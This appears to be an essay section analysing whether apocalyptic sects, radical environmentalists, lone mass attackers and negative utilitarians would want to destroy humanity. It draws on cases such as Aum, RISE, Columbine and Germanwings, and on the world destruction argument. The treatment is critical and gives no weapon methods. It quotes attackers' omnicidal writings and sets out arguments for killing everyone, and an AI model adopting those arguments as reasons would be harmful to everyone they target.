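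No group that sees death as an escape has yet tried to kill everyone, perhaps because its members can die immediately without spending years building a weapon. People willing to spend those years usually have plans for afterwards. A doctrine of compassion for outsiders could give those who want to die a reason to take everyone with them, but it would have to hold the group together through a long and dangerous project when members could get their reward at any time by dying.

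### Meggitt's case against "apocalyptic terrorism"

Justin Meggitt, a scholar of religion at Cambridge, argued in 2020 that the whole category of "apocalyptic" terrorism is a mistake. *The study of terrorism and the problem of "apocalyptic"* lists at least three ways that terrorism researchers use the adjective. Some mean only that the violence is catastrophic or threatens human existence. Others add features such as a wish to bring about a new world. A third group means that the terrorists' ideas descend from ancient apocalyptic literature. Even this last meaning is unstable, because biblical scholars dispute how far that literature was about the end of the world.

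The label also implies an existential threat that the record doesn't support. Meggitt notes that few terrorist attacks in recent decades have killed more than 100 people, and that none of those threatened the existence of anyone except the victims. He also complains that researchers treat "apocalyptic" and "religious" as near synonyms, which makes religious violence in general look irrational and unlimited. Heather Gregg's *Defining and Distinguishing Secular and Religious Terrorism* (2014) similarly argues that apocalyptic terrorism has received disproportionate attention, and that the resulting picture of religious terrorism leaves governments with few policy options.

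Meggitt argues that a group's apocalyptic beliefs predict its behaviour less reliably than researchers tend to assume. People may hold such beliefs superficially or only intermittently, and groups are often most violent when belief is fading and members are starting to leave. Many groups with strong apocalyptic beliefs are peaceful for generations. The Shakers, a Christian sect that expected the Second Coming, are remembered for their furniture and their ideas about gender. The end of the world has been central to the teaching of Jehovah's Witnesses throughout their long history. One of Meggitt's students told a class that he expected the world to end in his lifetime, as his father and grandfather had expected in theirs. Meggitt suggests that such belief may keep some people from turning to terrorism.

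It is also unclear whether the belief causes the violence when the two occur together. One study that Meggitt cites counted 300 ways that writers have claimed religion leads to violence. Attackers are often sending a message or performing a ritual, and their opponents may behave apocalyptically as well. Scholars also read too much into quotations from scripture. When Anders Breivik quoted a verse from Revelation about a pale horse in his manifesto, one author took it as proof that Revelation still inspires hatred of Muslims. Breivik quoted Revelation only once in the manifesto's 1,518 pages, the same number of times he quoted Tennyson.

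Meggitt also doubts that a term so closely tied to the Book of Revelation can describe Hindu or Buddhist movements, in which time may be cyclical, or fascists who hope for national rebirth. This objection applies less to Aum than one might expect, because Asahara himself took the idea of Armageddon from Revelation.

Meggitt calls the resulting error "pale horse syndrome", the tendency to see an existential threat too readily. The Pew figures show how many false positives this could produce. Forty-one per cent of American adults is nearly 100 million people. If, purely for illustration, one in a million of them were ready to act, an agency that treated the belief as a warning sign would have to find about 100 dangerous people among 100 million harmless ones. Narrowing the search to unusual sects helps only somewhat, because the Canadian Security Intelligence Service says in *Doomsday Religious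 Movements* (2002) that only a small fraction of non-traditional religious movements are hostile doomsday groups.

Aum, an atypical case, has probably made the error more likely. In *Spectres and shadows*, Reader (2002) examines how intelligence agencies, including the FBI in its Project Megiddo report on the year 2000, turned the group into the "textbook case" of millennial violence. Such mistakes can do harm. According to Humanities Futures' *Apocalyptic Politics*, Islamic State's "apocalyptic" character became part of the American rationale for military action after General Martin Dempsey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, used the word in August 2014. *Confronting Apocalyptic Terrorism*, which compares France and Japan and accepts the label "apocalyptic", argues that repression and overwhelming force help to produce more such terrorism.

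Meggitt proposes a moratorium on the term "apocalyptic terrorism" in a short paper. In the longer version, *The Problem of Apocalyptic Terrorism*, he also finds good grounds for abandoning the term, but accepts that this is unlikely and asks for a narrower definition and more caution.

### A group can risk extinction without wanting it

The critique shows that apocalyptic talk shouldn't be treated as evidence of intent, but it doesn't show that apocalyptic groups are harmless. The argument from past death tolls, for example, is based on what terrorists have done so far, and Aum planned to do much more than it managed.

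The better reply to Meggitt is that intent to cause extinction may not matter much. Kallenborn and Ackerman define existential terrorism as action that might cause existential harm "intentionally or unintentionally". Aum wanted a world war with survivors, but it could not have controlled the war, and survival would have depended on the governments fighting it. In Torres's terms, an extinction caused this way would be error.

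A sect may be more likely to make this error if it believes its members will be protected. Unlike a government that hopes to rule after a war, a sect that trusts its guru to look after the survivors has no reason to ask how many bombs would ruin the territory. Nakamura felt safer after noticing that no Aum members had been hurt in the subway, and another member concluded that Asahara had saved them by predicting the gas. People who reason this way about a nerve agent would probably not test a pathogen carefully.

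However, the reply applies to any reckless group with a powerful weapon, religious or not, so it gives no reason to single out believers in the apocalypse. It also depends on what a group is trying to bring about. Investigators would have to learn this from the group's plans, because its prophecies would look much like those of a peaceful congregation.

### How many groups qualify?

Of the apocalyptic groups that scholars have studied closely, probably none meets the strict definition of an omnicidal actor. Islamic State and the Christian Identity groups wanted to defeat their enemies, while members of Heaven's Gate wanted to leave Earth. Aum comes closest, and the remaining doubt is more about its leader, Asahara, than about the sect. Lifton thinks Asahara may have become psychotic before the end, and in that state he might have stopped caring whether anyone survived, as he had promised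 some would. There is no good evidence that he stopped caring, and several former members had pictured the sect's followers living on after Armageddon.

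## Do radical environmentalists want human extinction?

Anyone who survived a catastrophe could start damaging nature again, which gives radical environmentalists, unlike apocalyptic groups, a reason to want no survivors. A few have openly called for human extinction, but most of these reject killing. Most of the environmentalists who have planned or praised mass death wanted some people to live.

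### From deep ecology to extinction

The argument for extinction starts from deep ecology and needs four premises:

1. Other living things have value in themselves, whatever their use to people.
2. Humans are destroying them on an enormous scale.
3. Humans will go on doing so for as long as they exist.
4. The loss to other species outweighs everything that is good about human life.

If all four are true, the world would be better without humans.

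Radicals widely accept the first two premises. The *Earth First Statement of Principles and Membership Brochure*, from Earth First!, an American group known for blockading loggers, holds that humankind is "no greater than any other form of life" and threatens the planet's basic life processes. But the causes it lists include state capitalism, imperialism and excessive energy use, which people could give up without dying out. The third premise therefore depends on a stricter standard of harm, such as the one The Independent's *How to save the planet* attributes to the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT). By that standard, even turning on a tap does some damage, so only extinction would reduce the human impact to zero. It is not obvious why the target should be zero, since other animals also damage their surroundings.

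The fourth premise conflicts with deep ecology. In *Igniting a Revolution*, Best and Nocella reprint the movement's platform, which the philosophers Arne Naess and George Sessions wrote in 1984. Its first principle is that the flourishing of "human and nonhuman Life" has value, and its third allows people to reduce the diversity of life to meet vital needs. Someone who accepted these principles could want a much smaller human population but would have no reason to want human extinction.

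To illustrate the radical's reasoning, Torres asks us to imagine that the American cockroach had caused wild vertebrate populations to fall by 52% in forty years. We would exterminate the cockroach, so a radical might conclude that we should do the same to humans, the real cause. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because most of us would readily exterminate cockroaches only because we think their lives count for very little. A consistent deep ecologist would try to control the cockroaches and keep some alive.

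Even if the world would be better without humans, killing them would be justified only if it is right to kill people without their consent for the sake of other species. Most deep ecologists reject this fifth premise. The FBI has ranked affiliates of the Earth Liberation Front among the most serious domestic terrorist threats in the United States, but the group tells its members to inflict economic damage while taking "all necessary precautions against harming any animal, human and non-human". Arson can kill people even if the arsonist doesn't intend it, but the rule follows naturally from deep ecology's view that humans and other animals have equal worth.

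An omnicidal environmentalist would have to accept all five premises. The best-known cases mostly stop short of that:

| Case | Outcome wanted | Accepted killing? | How serious? |
|---|---|---|---|
| VHEMT | Extinction | No | Sincere about not having children, playful in tone |
| Gaia Liberation Front | Extinction | Yes, on paper | Probably satire, at least in part |
| *Earth First! Journal* notice, 1989 | Extinction | Yes, on paper | Satire |
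| Pentti Linkola | A much smaller population | Yes, in words | Sincere opinion, no known plot |
| James Lee | An end to births | Threatened hostages | Real violence |
| Ted Kaczynski | An end to industrial society | Yes | Real violence |
| RISE | A new start with a chosen few | Yes | Real plot, abandoned |

### Extinction by choice

The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement (VHEMT) asks people to stop having children so that humanity gradually disappears. Its spokesman uses the pseudonym Les U. Knight, and its motto is "May we live long and die out". *These EXIT Times* (1991), its first newsletter, states that the movement has never supported involuntary extinction or extermination.

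The newsletter rejects violence on both practical and moral grounds. It argues that a disease would have to kill more than 260,000 people every day merely to stop the population growing, and that no known disease could kill everyone. Wars don't help either, because both sides tend to have more children afterwards. It also calls killing people "immoral", an objection that would remain even if someone invented a sufficiently deadly weapon. A sincere VHEMT volunteer would also refuse to press a button that sterilised everyone, because nobody else would have agreed to it.

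VHEMT jokes constantly. Knight's *These EXIT Times, Special Earth First! Journal Edition* (2000) includes a vasectomy rap. On whether VHEMT is serious, the 1991 newsletter says that the situation would be unbearable without humour, and it puts the chances of everyone volunteering at "slim and none". Grist (2010) describes the movement as a creative way to talk about population without calling for coercion. This seems about right as an account of its effect, though Knight does appear to believe that extinction would be best.

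One of the jokes, an "Eco Depth Gauge", shows how close the peaceful and violent positions are. It lists opinions from least to most extreme, and readers go down the list until they disagree with one. The first is that we should look after the planet because it is a valuable tool. Near the bottom is VHEMT's own view, that humans are too great a threat and should phase themselves out. The next is that humans should be painlessly exterminated, and the last is that only a horrible disease from outer space would be fair.

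### The Gaia Liberation Front and the 1989 notice

The Gaia Liberation Front went further. It did not object to voluntary extinction but thought it would take too long. Of all the cases here, its manifesto comes closest to stating a full omnicidal doctrine. Kallenborn and Ackerman quote it as an example of extreme environmentalism.

There are good reasons to doubt that the manifesto was sincere. Its subtitle, which Kallenborn and Ackerman record in a footnote, is "A Modest Proposal", the title of Jonathan Swift's 1729 satire recommending that the Irish poor sell their babies as food. The Church of Euthanasia hosts the text on its website and lists the Front as a "sister organization" alongside the First Church of Christ, Abortionist. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Church of Euthanasia Timeline*, the Church modelled its protests on Dada, the nonsensical anti-art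 movement of the early twentieth century. The same profile calls the Front "amorphous", and nothing suggests that it ever had an organised membership or a weapon.

Satire can still express a real belief. Nielsen discusses the Church as a parody religion and says that slogans such as "Eat people, not animals" are deliberately provocative, but that its core message is that humanity should disappear to protect the planet. The Front may likewise have thought extinction desirable while talking about viruses only for effect. Readers at the time couldn't tell whether it was serious. In the mailing-list post *Human Extinction*, Avatar Polymorph (1998) quotes someone who thought that the Front and VHEMT both seemed serious but read more like black humour.

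Kallenborn and Ackerman quote a 1989 notice in the *Earth First! Journal* as an "urgent" appeal for research on a virus that would eliminate humanity and spare every other species. They don't mention that it appeared in a spoof supplement called "Mirth First!", which was dated 1 April 1990 although the issue came out in September 1989. The author signed the notice "Gula", and the same page carried a quiz to help readers find out how misanthropic they were and an essay by a "Deeply Emeritus Professor of Environmental Fabric Design". The notice was a joke, and it is poor evidence that anyone wanted such a virus.

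Some writers in the journal were more serious about welcoming deaths. In 1987 it published an article by a contributor calling himself "Miss Ann Thropy" that celebrated AIDS as a check on population. Fifth Estate (1989), a radical paper that had criticised Earth First!, accepted that this might have been a sick joke but said that later articles could not be, because they made a developed and supposedly scientific case. One of these, by Daniel Conner in Earth First! (1987), suggested that few radical environmentalists would miss the irony if the Earth shook off some of its people just as humans were claiming to have conquered disease. Yet Conner denied that any environmentalist would dream of becoming an "active agent" of population reduction. His attitude is callous, but someone who holds it may still be unwilling to start an epidemic.

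### Plans that left survivors

Linkola, the Finnish environmentalist who said he would press a button if it killed millions, was serious. Jahsonic's *RIP Pentti Linkola* quotes a 1994 *Wall Street Journal* profile in which he proposed ending aid to poor countries, refusing refugees and forcing abortions on people who already had two children. He said the world should then find a way to get rid of the "extra billions". He thought there were 2.5 times as many people as the Earth could support. About 5.6 billion people were alive at the time, so his estimate implied a reduction of more than three billion, which would leave more than two billion alive.

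Linkola also planned for survivors. In *Nature's Stocktaker*, zermatist writes that a 1988 documentary presented his ideal Finland as a country of about a million people, roughly a fifth of its population at the time. Linkola wanted more deaths than any government has ever caused, but he would have had to refuse to press a button that killed everyone. He made his living by fishing and seems to have done nothing violent himself.

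RISE, by contrast, was a real plot. Two students in Chicago, Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera, started the group in late 1971. Schwandner argued in a six-page manifesto that humanity was destroying itself as well as the planet, according to a case study quoted in *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E* (Koerner, 2013). The group planned for eight couples to survive and repopulate the Earth.

The two narrowed their plan when they tried to carry it out. Tucker (1999), in *Historical Trends Related to Bioterrorism*, records that their target was at first the entire world and later the residents of five states around Chicago. They abandoned the attack and fled to Cuba after someone discovered their preparations. Newspapers treated them as incompetent fools, but according to the case study that Koerner quotes, they could have done serious damage.

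The smaller attack could not have achieved the manifesto's purpose, since it would have left billions of people alive. Had the original plan somehow worked, it would have left only eight couples, with little margin for illness, infertility or conflict. Schwandner wanted humanity to continue, but he was willing to risk its survival on that small group.

### Would Lee and Kaczynski have pressed the button?

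Torres guesses that James Lee would have pressed a hypothetical button that sterilised everyone. Lee had brought a gun and explosives to the Discovery Channel's building. Torres reports that during hours of negotiation Lee demanded programmes on how to "reverse human civilization", and that he had written that children were future pollution and their parents current pollution. Police snipers shot him dead when he aimed at a hostage.

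The verdict is plausible for a sterilisation button. Lee wanted births to stop and had shown that he would use force. But he used force to demand television programmes, which suggests that he still hoped to persuade people. More importantly, pressing a sterilisation button would not have required him to decide whether to kill people, the question that separates VHEMT's view from the Gaia Liberation Front's. His description of parents as pollution shows contempt for living people, but the demands that Torres reports did not include their deaths, and nobody can say whether he would have pressed a button that killed them.

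The case that Kaczynski would have pressed his button is stronger, because the one Torres imagines for him would end technological civilisation, which Kaczynski said he wanted. In the manifesto passage Torres quotes, Kaczynski calls for a revolution against "the economic and technological basis of the present society", whether violent or peaceful, sudden or spread over decades. His bombs killed three people between 1978 and 1995 without bringing that revolution any closer, so it is hard to believe that he would have refused to press the button.

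Torres's statement that people "might die in the process" is an understatement, because most of the world depends on industry for its food and suddenly ending it would probably starve billions. Kaczynski's button would therefore do much of what Linkola wanted, although the deaths were not Kaczynski's goal. It would still leave people living as hunter-gatherers, who might eventually rebuild industry.

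### Will ecological decline produce more ecoterrorism?

Torres predicted in 2016 that ecoterrorism would become a greater threat in the coming decades, and quoted a similar forecast by the religion scholar Frances Flannery. Torres expected more people to blame industrial society as environmental damage became more obvious, and thought a sudden collapse of ecosystems could push activists towards violence. Torres also cited Flannery's finding that well-educated men who are comfortable with technology are the largest group within the Earth Liberation Front.

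There is little evidence so far for Torres's forecast. The Earth Liberation Front's arson campaign in the United States peaked around the turn of the century and faded after a wave of federal arrests in 2005 and 2006, even as the climate kept warming. Policing appears to have mattered more than the state of the planet. Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote seven years after the forecast, yet all their examples of extreme environmentalism date from the twentieth century. The 2025 Palm Springs bombing was motivated by concern about suffering, not wild nature. However, these are only a few well-known cases, and sabotage could easily have increased without adding to them. Ten years is also a short time in which to test a forecast about decades.

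The forecast is more convincing for sabotage than for omnicide. Worsening damage would strengthen the second premise of the argument for extinction, and repeated political failure might persuade more people of the third, but neither would show that killing is right. When environmental ideas have contributed to mass murder since 2016, the killers have targeted particular groups. The gunman who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019 called himself an "eco-fascist" in his manifesto. The man who killed 23 people in El Paso, Texas, later that year complained about pollution and overconsumption in his own manifesto. Both were trying to drive out immigrants and expected their own people to keep the land.

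## Would lone attackers destroy the world if they could?

Torres uses the term "idiosyncratic actor" for an attacker who acts for reasons of their own, which may be revenge, despair, a delusion or a belief system that nobody else shares. Sects and radical environmentalists, by contrast, have doctrines that outsiders can study.

Torres's definition of the type in *Agential Risks* requires a wish to destroy humanity or civilisation, but in the *Bulletin* Torres describes people, such as school shooters, who want to kill as many others as possible before they die. Many known attackers fit the second definition, but there may be none who fit the first unless we assume that someone who murders 13 people would murder eight billion given the chance.

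Torres leans towards assuming that lone attackers would destroy the world if they could. Torres also claims that this type may have the most potential members, but gives no count to support this. The likely reasoning is that grievances are common everywhere, and people can hate everyone around them without joining a sect or accepting a philosophy. Torres expects environmental decline to produce more such attackers, because desperate people may bully one another more.

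### From murder-suicide to omnicide

The idea that a lone attacker might commit murder-suicide on the scale of the planet rests on an inference with three steps:

1. Some people want to kill others and then die.
2. Their weapons, and not their wishes, limit how many people they kill.
3. Some of them would therefore kill everyone if they had a weapon that could do it.

The first step is plainly true, so the argument depends on the second. The second step holds for an attacker who hates everybody, but not for one who wants particular people dead or wants survivors to notice the attack.

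Torres admits that the individual cases may look too anecdotal to be useful, but replies that statistical outliers are the people to worry about if one person could destroy the world. This reply is reasonable, but it means a lot depends on reading a few cases correctly.

### Eric Harris

Harris and his partner, Dylan Klebold, planned the April 1999 Columbine attack mainly as a bombing. They put propane bombs in the school cafeteria, which Torres says could have killed all 488 students there. *The Search for Truth at Columbine* (Langman, 2008) reports that they also left bombs in their cars that might have killed parents, journalists and rescue workers. The bombs failed, and the pair shot and killed 13 people.

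The plan supports the second step of the inference, because faulty bombs kept the death toll down. Langman, a psychologist who studies school shooters, finds that it had no specific targets. In a video, Harris even left his belongings to two of his best friends "if you guys live".

Harris's writings went much further than the attack. He wrote "Kill mankind" and that "no one should survive", and elsewhere that he thought he would want humans to go extinct. But he kept changing his mind about whom to spare. Langman (2009), in *Themes in the Writings of Eric Harris*, gives page references to the police file that show how quickly he did so. On the page after "Kill mankind", Harris wondered about sparing tribes in the rainforest. On the next page he wanted to kill everyone except about five people. On the page after that he would have spared around ten people in the world, and also up to 100 in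 his school alone.

Nobody could find a settled goal in this. The exceptions may not mean much, since Harris was prepared to blow up his friends. His wish for an audience is harder to reconcile with pressing a button that would end humanity. Kate Battan, the lead investigator, told the reporter Dave Cullen that she thought fame was the biggest reason for the attack, and other key investigators agreed. In Salon's *Kill mankind. No one should survive* (1999), Cullen reports that the pair expected daily news stories and a cult following. Harris addressed the people who would write and read about him, and he told the school not to change its policies after the attack.

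Torres suggests that a doomsday button would have been the best possible way for the pair to show others "who's boss", but using it would have left no one alive to see that. Kallenborn and Ackerman point out that a person destroying humanity might still be sending a message to God, nature or an alien race, but Harris was writing for the media and the people he knew.

Torres supports the view that the pair wanted revenge on bullies by citing a finding that bullying played a part in over 66% of premeditated school shootings. But Langman found twelve reasons for killing in Harris's writings, and only one concerned being picked on. Most of the others expressed contempt or a wish to play God. Harris wrote that he would love to be the "ultimate judge" of who lived and who died, which again requires some people to live.

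Harris is still the best example offered of the inference. He might well have pressed the button on some days. The case for including Klebold is weaker because Harris made these statements.

### Marvin Heemeyer

Torres uses Heemeyer as a model of someone who might try to destroy civilisation without intending to kill anybody. Heemeyer's dispute with the town of Granby, Colorado, began over a sewer connection. Route Fifty's *Lessons From a Small-Town Bulldozer Rampage in Colorado* (2018) reports that he spent seven months secretly armouring his bulldozer. In June 2004 he drove it through 13 structures in a little over two hours, causing $7 million of damage, and then shot himself.

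Nobody else died, but this was probably not because Heemeyer took care. The sheriff's department thought it had more to do with luck than intent, according to Snopes (2017). Heemeyer fired at the owner of a concrete plant and at two state troopers who had not yet fired at him. He also fired 15 rounds at electrical transformers and propane tanks, and an explosion could have endangered anyone within half a mile. He hit an inhabited house, according to The Denver Gazette's *The ‘Killdozer’ rampage that caused $7 million of damage* (2025). The editor of the local newspaper told Colorado Public Radio that he would have died if he had tripped on his way out of the collapsing newsroom. Torres concedes in a footnote that luck may have played a part.

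Heemeyer was therefore more willing to kill than Torres's main text suggests, but his choice of targets counts against the inference. The police could not stop his machine, yet he used it mostly on the property of people he blamed, including town trustees and a dead former mayor. A weapon that destroyed civilisation would also have killed his snowmobiling friends.

Torres asks what would happen if someone like Heemeyer held a grudge against civilisation as a whole. Such a person would be dangerous, but Heemeyer had no such grudge. His attack shows how much effort a person may put into a grudge, but it gives no reason to expect the grudge to widen to include everyone.

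### The Germanwings co-pilot

On 24 March 2015 the co-pilot of a Germanwings flight from Barcelona to Düsseldorf deliberately crashed the plane, killing himself and the 149 other people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, describes the sequence in its *Final Report* (2016). He waited until the captain had left the cockpit, and about half a minute later he set the autopilot's target altitude to 100 feet, the lowest setting available. He kept the door locked while people outside called, knocked and finally tried to break in. The plane hit a mountainside in the French Alps about ten minutes after it began to descend.

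This crash may be the closest real event to the doomsday-button test. The co-pilot's job gave him the means, he needed no accomplice, and he could start the disaster by changing a setting. He also had ten minutes to change his mind. The crash shows that someone can go through with killing many strangers without any known grievance against them.

It does not show that he wanted everyone dead. The Flight Safety Foundation quotes the investigators' conclusion that he had "decided to commit suicide". The passengers were certain to die, but there is no good evidence that killing them was his purpose, so in Torres's terms he was suicidal but not omnicidal.

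Someone that indifferent to other people's lives might still press an extinction button if it were the easiest way to die. Such a person, unlike Harris, could commit omnicide without hating humanity, but only if the button were already within reach.

### Targets and audiences

Larger studies suggest that most attackers have more in common with Heemeyer than with Harris. *A Study of the Pre-Attack Behaviors of Active Shooters in the United States* (Silver, Simons and Craun, 2018), an FBI report, covers 63 people who carried out shootings in public or populated places between 2000 and 2013. In 64% of cases, the shooter had targeted at least one of the victims. The most common grievance was about how another person or an employer had treated the shooter. Of the shooters, 48% had shown suicidal thoughts or behaviour beforehand, so even the first step of the inference does not fit all of them.

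School attackers look similar. For *The Final Report and Findings of the Safe School Initiative*, published by the US Secret Service and the Department of Education, Vossekuil and colleagues (2002) studied 41 attackers in 37 incidents. In 73% of the incidents, the attacker had a grievance against at least one target. Revenge was a motive for 61% of the attackers, suicide or desperation for 27%, and attention or recognition for 24%. Many had more than one motive.

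On these figures, fame matters less to the typical school attacker than it apparently did to Harris. The main problem with the inference is that most attackers start with a particular target. If attackers generally wanted as many deaths as possible, we would expect them to choose crowds of strangers more often than they do. However, an attacker can start with one enemy and go on to shoot strangers, and neither study examined whether any attacker wanted humanity to end.

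Fame may matter more among attackers who imitate earlier ones. SchoolShooters.info's *Eric Harris* describes a chart in which Langman traces Columbine's apparent influence on two decades of later attacks. An imitator who hopes to inspire the next attack needs people left alive to carry it out.

### Do written wishes predict anything?

No study seems to have followed people who wrote that they wanted humanity dead to see how many became violent. Researchers usually start with attackers and look back through their writings, so they can learn how often attackers write such things, but not how often people who write them go on to attack. One of the Columbine investigators told Salon that many 14- to 16-year-olds talk as Harris did, and that he differed from them by acting on it.

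More specific statements were better guides in both American cases. Heemeyer told at least four people that he was going to "bulldoze the town", and they assumed he was bluffing. According to SchoolShooters.info, a complaint in March 1998 described Harris's bomb-making and his threat to kill a particular student. The sheriff's office drafted a search warrant request but never carried out the search.

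Harris's stated wish to kill everyone is harder to assess because he had no means of acting on it. His attack on his school doesn't show whether he meant it, since a boy who was only showing off might also have attacked his school.

### Attackers with no clear ideology

In 2025, US federal prosecutors and the FBI began using the term "nihilistic violent extremism" for crimes that stem mainly from hatred of society at large and a wish to make it collapse through indiscriminate violence. People who commit such crimes seem much like Torres's idiosyncratic actor. After a shooter killed two children at a Catholic church in Minneapolis that August, the acting US attorney said the shooter had expressed hatred of almost every group imaginable.

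The new category suggests that hatred as broad as Harris's was not unique. It is weaker evidence that such attackers would kill everyone if they could. Its defining goal is the collapse of society, which some people could survive, and the Minneapolis shooter had written the names of earlier mass killers on the weapons, which suggests a wish to share their notoriety. The term is also a label that investigators apply to cases, and it does not establish what the attackers would have done with a more powerful weapon.

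### Mental illness

There is no good evidence that mental illness makes people omnicidal. Jeffrey Swanson, a sociologist who studies violence and mental illness, has estimated that serious mental illness accounts for only about 4% of violence in the United States. Readers could infer a link to omnicide from Kallenborn and Ackerman, who mention how common mental illness is when they argue that somebody will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity.

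Mass attackers are more troubled than the general population, though a diagnosis often doesn't capture their problems. The FBI study could confirm that 25% of its 63 shooters had ever been diagnosed with a mental illness, including only three with a psychotic disorder. But 62% had seemed to struggle with problems such as depression, anxiety or paranoia in the year before the attack. Hundreds of millions of people have such problems and almost none of them attack anyone, so these problems alone cannot explain the attacks.

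Diagnoses of famous attackers need similar care. SchoolShooters.info's *Why Kids Kill* describes a book in which Langman sorts ten school shooters into psychopathic, psychotic and traumatised types. Ten cases are too few to show how common each type is. Immelman (2004), in *Eric Harris*, found Harris's personality consistent with "malignant narcissism", but inferred this from Harris's writing without a clinical examination. Torres calls Heemeyer "delusional", apparently because Heemeyer thought God had given him his task. Heemeyer also held a belief that many mentally healthy people share. The newspaper editor he nearly killed told Route Fifty that Heemeyer had arrived in Granby already convinced that small-town establishments conspire against the common man.

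Illness was clearly part of the Germanwings case. According to the BEA, the co-pilot had recovered from a severe depressive episode in 2009, and from December 2014 he showed symptoms that could be consistent with psychotic depression. Two weeks before the crash, a doctor diagnosed a possible psychosis and recommended hospital treatment. Neither the co-pilot nor his doctors told the aviation authorities, and his employer did not know he was unfit to fly.

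The investigators thought he had probably feared losing his right to fly. Their recommendations included support programmes for pilots and measures to soften the consequences of losing a licence, so that pilots have less to fear from reporting an illness. Treating mental illness as a sign of omnicidal intent would give them more reason to hide it.

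## Does negative utilitarianism imply a duty to destroy the world?

Negative utilitarians give weight only to suffering, and people who don't exist can't suffer, so their view seems to imply a duty to kill everyone painlessly if one can. This objection, called the world destruction argument, is the main reason negative utilitarians appear on lists of possible omnicidal actors. Philosophers usually present it as a reason to prefer traditional utilitarianism, which also counts happiness. But traditional utilitarianism can also require killing everyone, if happier beings would replace them.

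### Popper's proposal and Smart's reply

The debate began when the philosopher Karl Popper proposed, in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), replacing the utilitarian aim of the greatest happiness for the greatest number with "the least amount of avoidable suffering for all". He thought that we are directly called on to help people who are suffering, but not in the same way to make contented people happier. He also denied that one person's pleasure could outweigh another's pain.

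The best-known reply is R. N. Smart's two-page paper *Negative Utilitarianism* (1958), which imagines a ruler with a weapon that could destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Everyone alive would otherwise suffer at least a little before dying naturally, so using the weapon would be certain to reduce suffering, and a negative utilitarian would have to call it the ruler's duty. Smart expected his readers to call it wicked. He named the ruler the "benevolent world-exploder" and made the same point about single murders, since a stab in the back hurts less than the toothache and illness most people will otherwise suffer.

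*The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) reports that the Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius published a version of the argument in 1955, three years before Smart. Hedenius directed it at his own theory, under which no amount of good can make up for certain evils. The 1958 paper is by R. N. (Ninian) Smart, who is easily confused with his brother J. J. C. Smart, a prominent utilitarian. In his own *Negative utilitarianism* (1989), J. J. C. Smart names Ninian as the author of the original argument.

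Popper probably never held the theory that R. N. Smart attacked. He listed the reduction of suffering alongside two other principles, tolerating the tolerant and resisting tyranny, and a ruler who kills everyone seems to violate both. Smart anticipated this defence and answered that we resist tyranny because it leads to misery in the long run, which could not happen if the world were destroyed. He added that even if the other principles matter independently of suffering, anyone who takes suffering seriously should let its reduction override them. This assumes what it needs to prove, because someone who holds three principles doesn't always have to give the same one priority.

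Popper's answer is disputed. Toby Ord's *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* reports that Popper agreed Smart's conclusion follows if minimising suffering is the test of right action, but said he had meant minimising suffering only as one of three rules of thumb for public policy. The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Point-by-point critique of Ord's "Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian"* objects that Popper called the fight against suffering a duty and treated it as especially urgent. Both agree that he was not a negative utilitarian.

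### The argument step by step

Stated in full, the argument has four premises and two conclusions:

1. According to negative utilitarianism, an act is right if and only if it results in a sum of suffering at least as small as the sum resulting from any other available act.
2. Someone can kill everyone painlessly.
3. Every other act available to this person would result in more suffering.
4. Negative utilitarianism therefore implies that killing everyone is the only right act, and so a duty.
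5. Killing everyone would be wrong.
6. Negative utilitarianism is therefore false.

The argument is valid, so a defender of negative utilitarianism has to reject a premise or accept the conclusion. Many deny that killing everyone would in practice leave the least suffering, in part because wild animals would remain and continue to suffer. This may be true of any real attempt, but it doesn't address a hypothetical case in which the weapon works perfectly and ends all sentient life. Other defenders accept the killing as the lesser evil.

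Premise 3 also matters because if another act would abolish suffering and leave everyone alive, it would tie with killing everyone, which would then be permissible but not required. The same tie would arise in a world that had no suffering to begin with, so negative utilitarianism would permit someone to kill a population of perfectly happy people for no reason.

Traditional utilitarianism has a criterion of the same form, under which an act is right if and only if no other available act would result in a greater sum of happiness minus suffering. Neither criterion includes a separate rule against killing, so both permit any killing that produces the best total.

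### A worked example

Suppose a ruler has three options. Humanity can continue, with 1,000 units of happiness and 100 of suffering. The ruler can painlessly kill everyone, leaving no happiness or suffering. Or the ruler can painlessly kill everyone and create new beings, who will have 1,500 units of happiness and 150 of suffering.

| Option | Happiness | Suffering | Happiness minus suffering |
|---|---|---|---|
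| Humanity continues | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |
| Painless extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Killing and replacement | 1,500 | 150 | 1,350 |

A negative utilitarian looks only at the suffering column, and so must choose extinction and rank replacement as the worst option. A traditional utilitarian looks at the last column, where replacement ranks first and extinction ranks last. Although the two theories rank these options in opposite order, both imply that the ruler should kill everyone now alive.

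Some philosophers take a middle position and count both happiness and suffering but give suffering extra weight. If each unit of suffering counts *k* times as much as a unit of happiness, the value of an outcome is happiness − *k* × suffering. Continuing is then worth 1,000 − 100*k* and extinction is worth 0, so extinction is better when *k* exceeds 10. In general, extinction is better than continuing when *k* is greater than the ratio of happiness to suffering.

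In this example, no weight *k* makes continuing humanity the single best option. Replacement is worth 1,500 − 150*k*, which is more than continuing for every *k* below 10, and all three options tie at exactly 10. This result depends partly on the numbers chosen, which give the new beings the same ratio of happiness to suffering as humans. If the new beings had 200 units of suffering instead of 150, continuing humanity would be the best option for any weight between 5 and 10.

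### Knutsson's five elimination arguments

Knutsson collects five cases of this kind, which he calls elimination arguments. Two count against negative utilitarianism:

- **Elimination:** Someone can painlessly kill all humans, or all sentient beings on Earth. This is the case that Hedenius and Smart described.
- **Paradise with Suffering:** The world has become a paradise but would still contain some suffering, perhaps mild and brief. Someone can kill everyone in it instantly and painlessly.

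The other three count against traditional utilitarianism:

- **Traditional Utilitarian Elimination:** The future will contain more suffering than happiness if humans or other sentient beings survive. Someone can painlessly kill them all.
- **Suboptimal Earth:** Someone can kill everyone and replace them with genetically modified beings, brains in vats or sentient machines. The future total of well-being would be greater, though possibly only slightly.
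- **Suboptimal Paradise:** The world is a paradise with no suffering at all. Someone can kill everyone in it and replace them with beings who have slightly more well-being in total.

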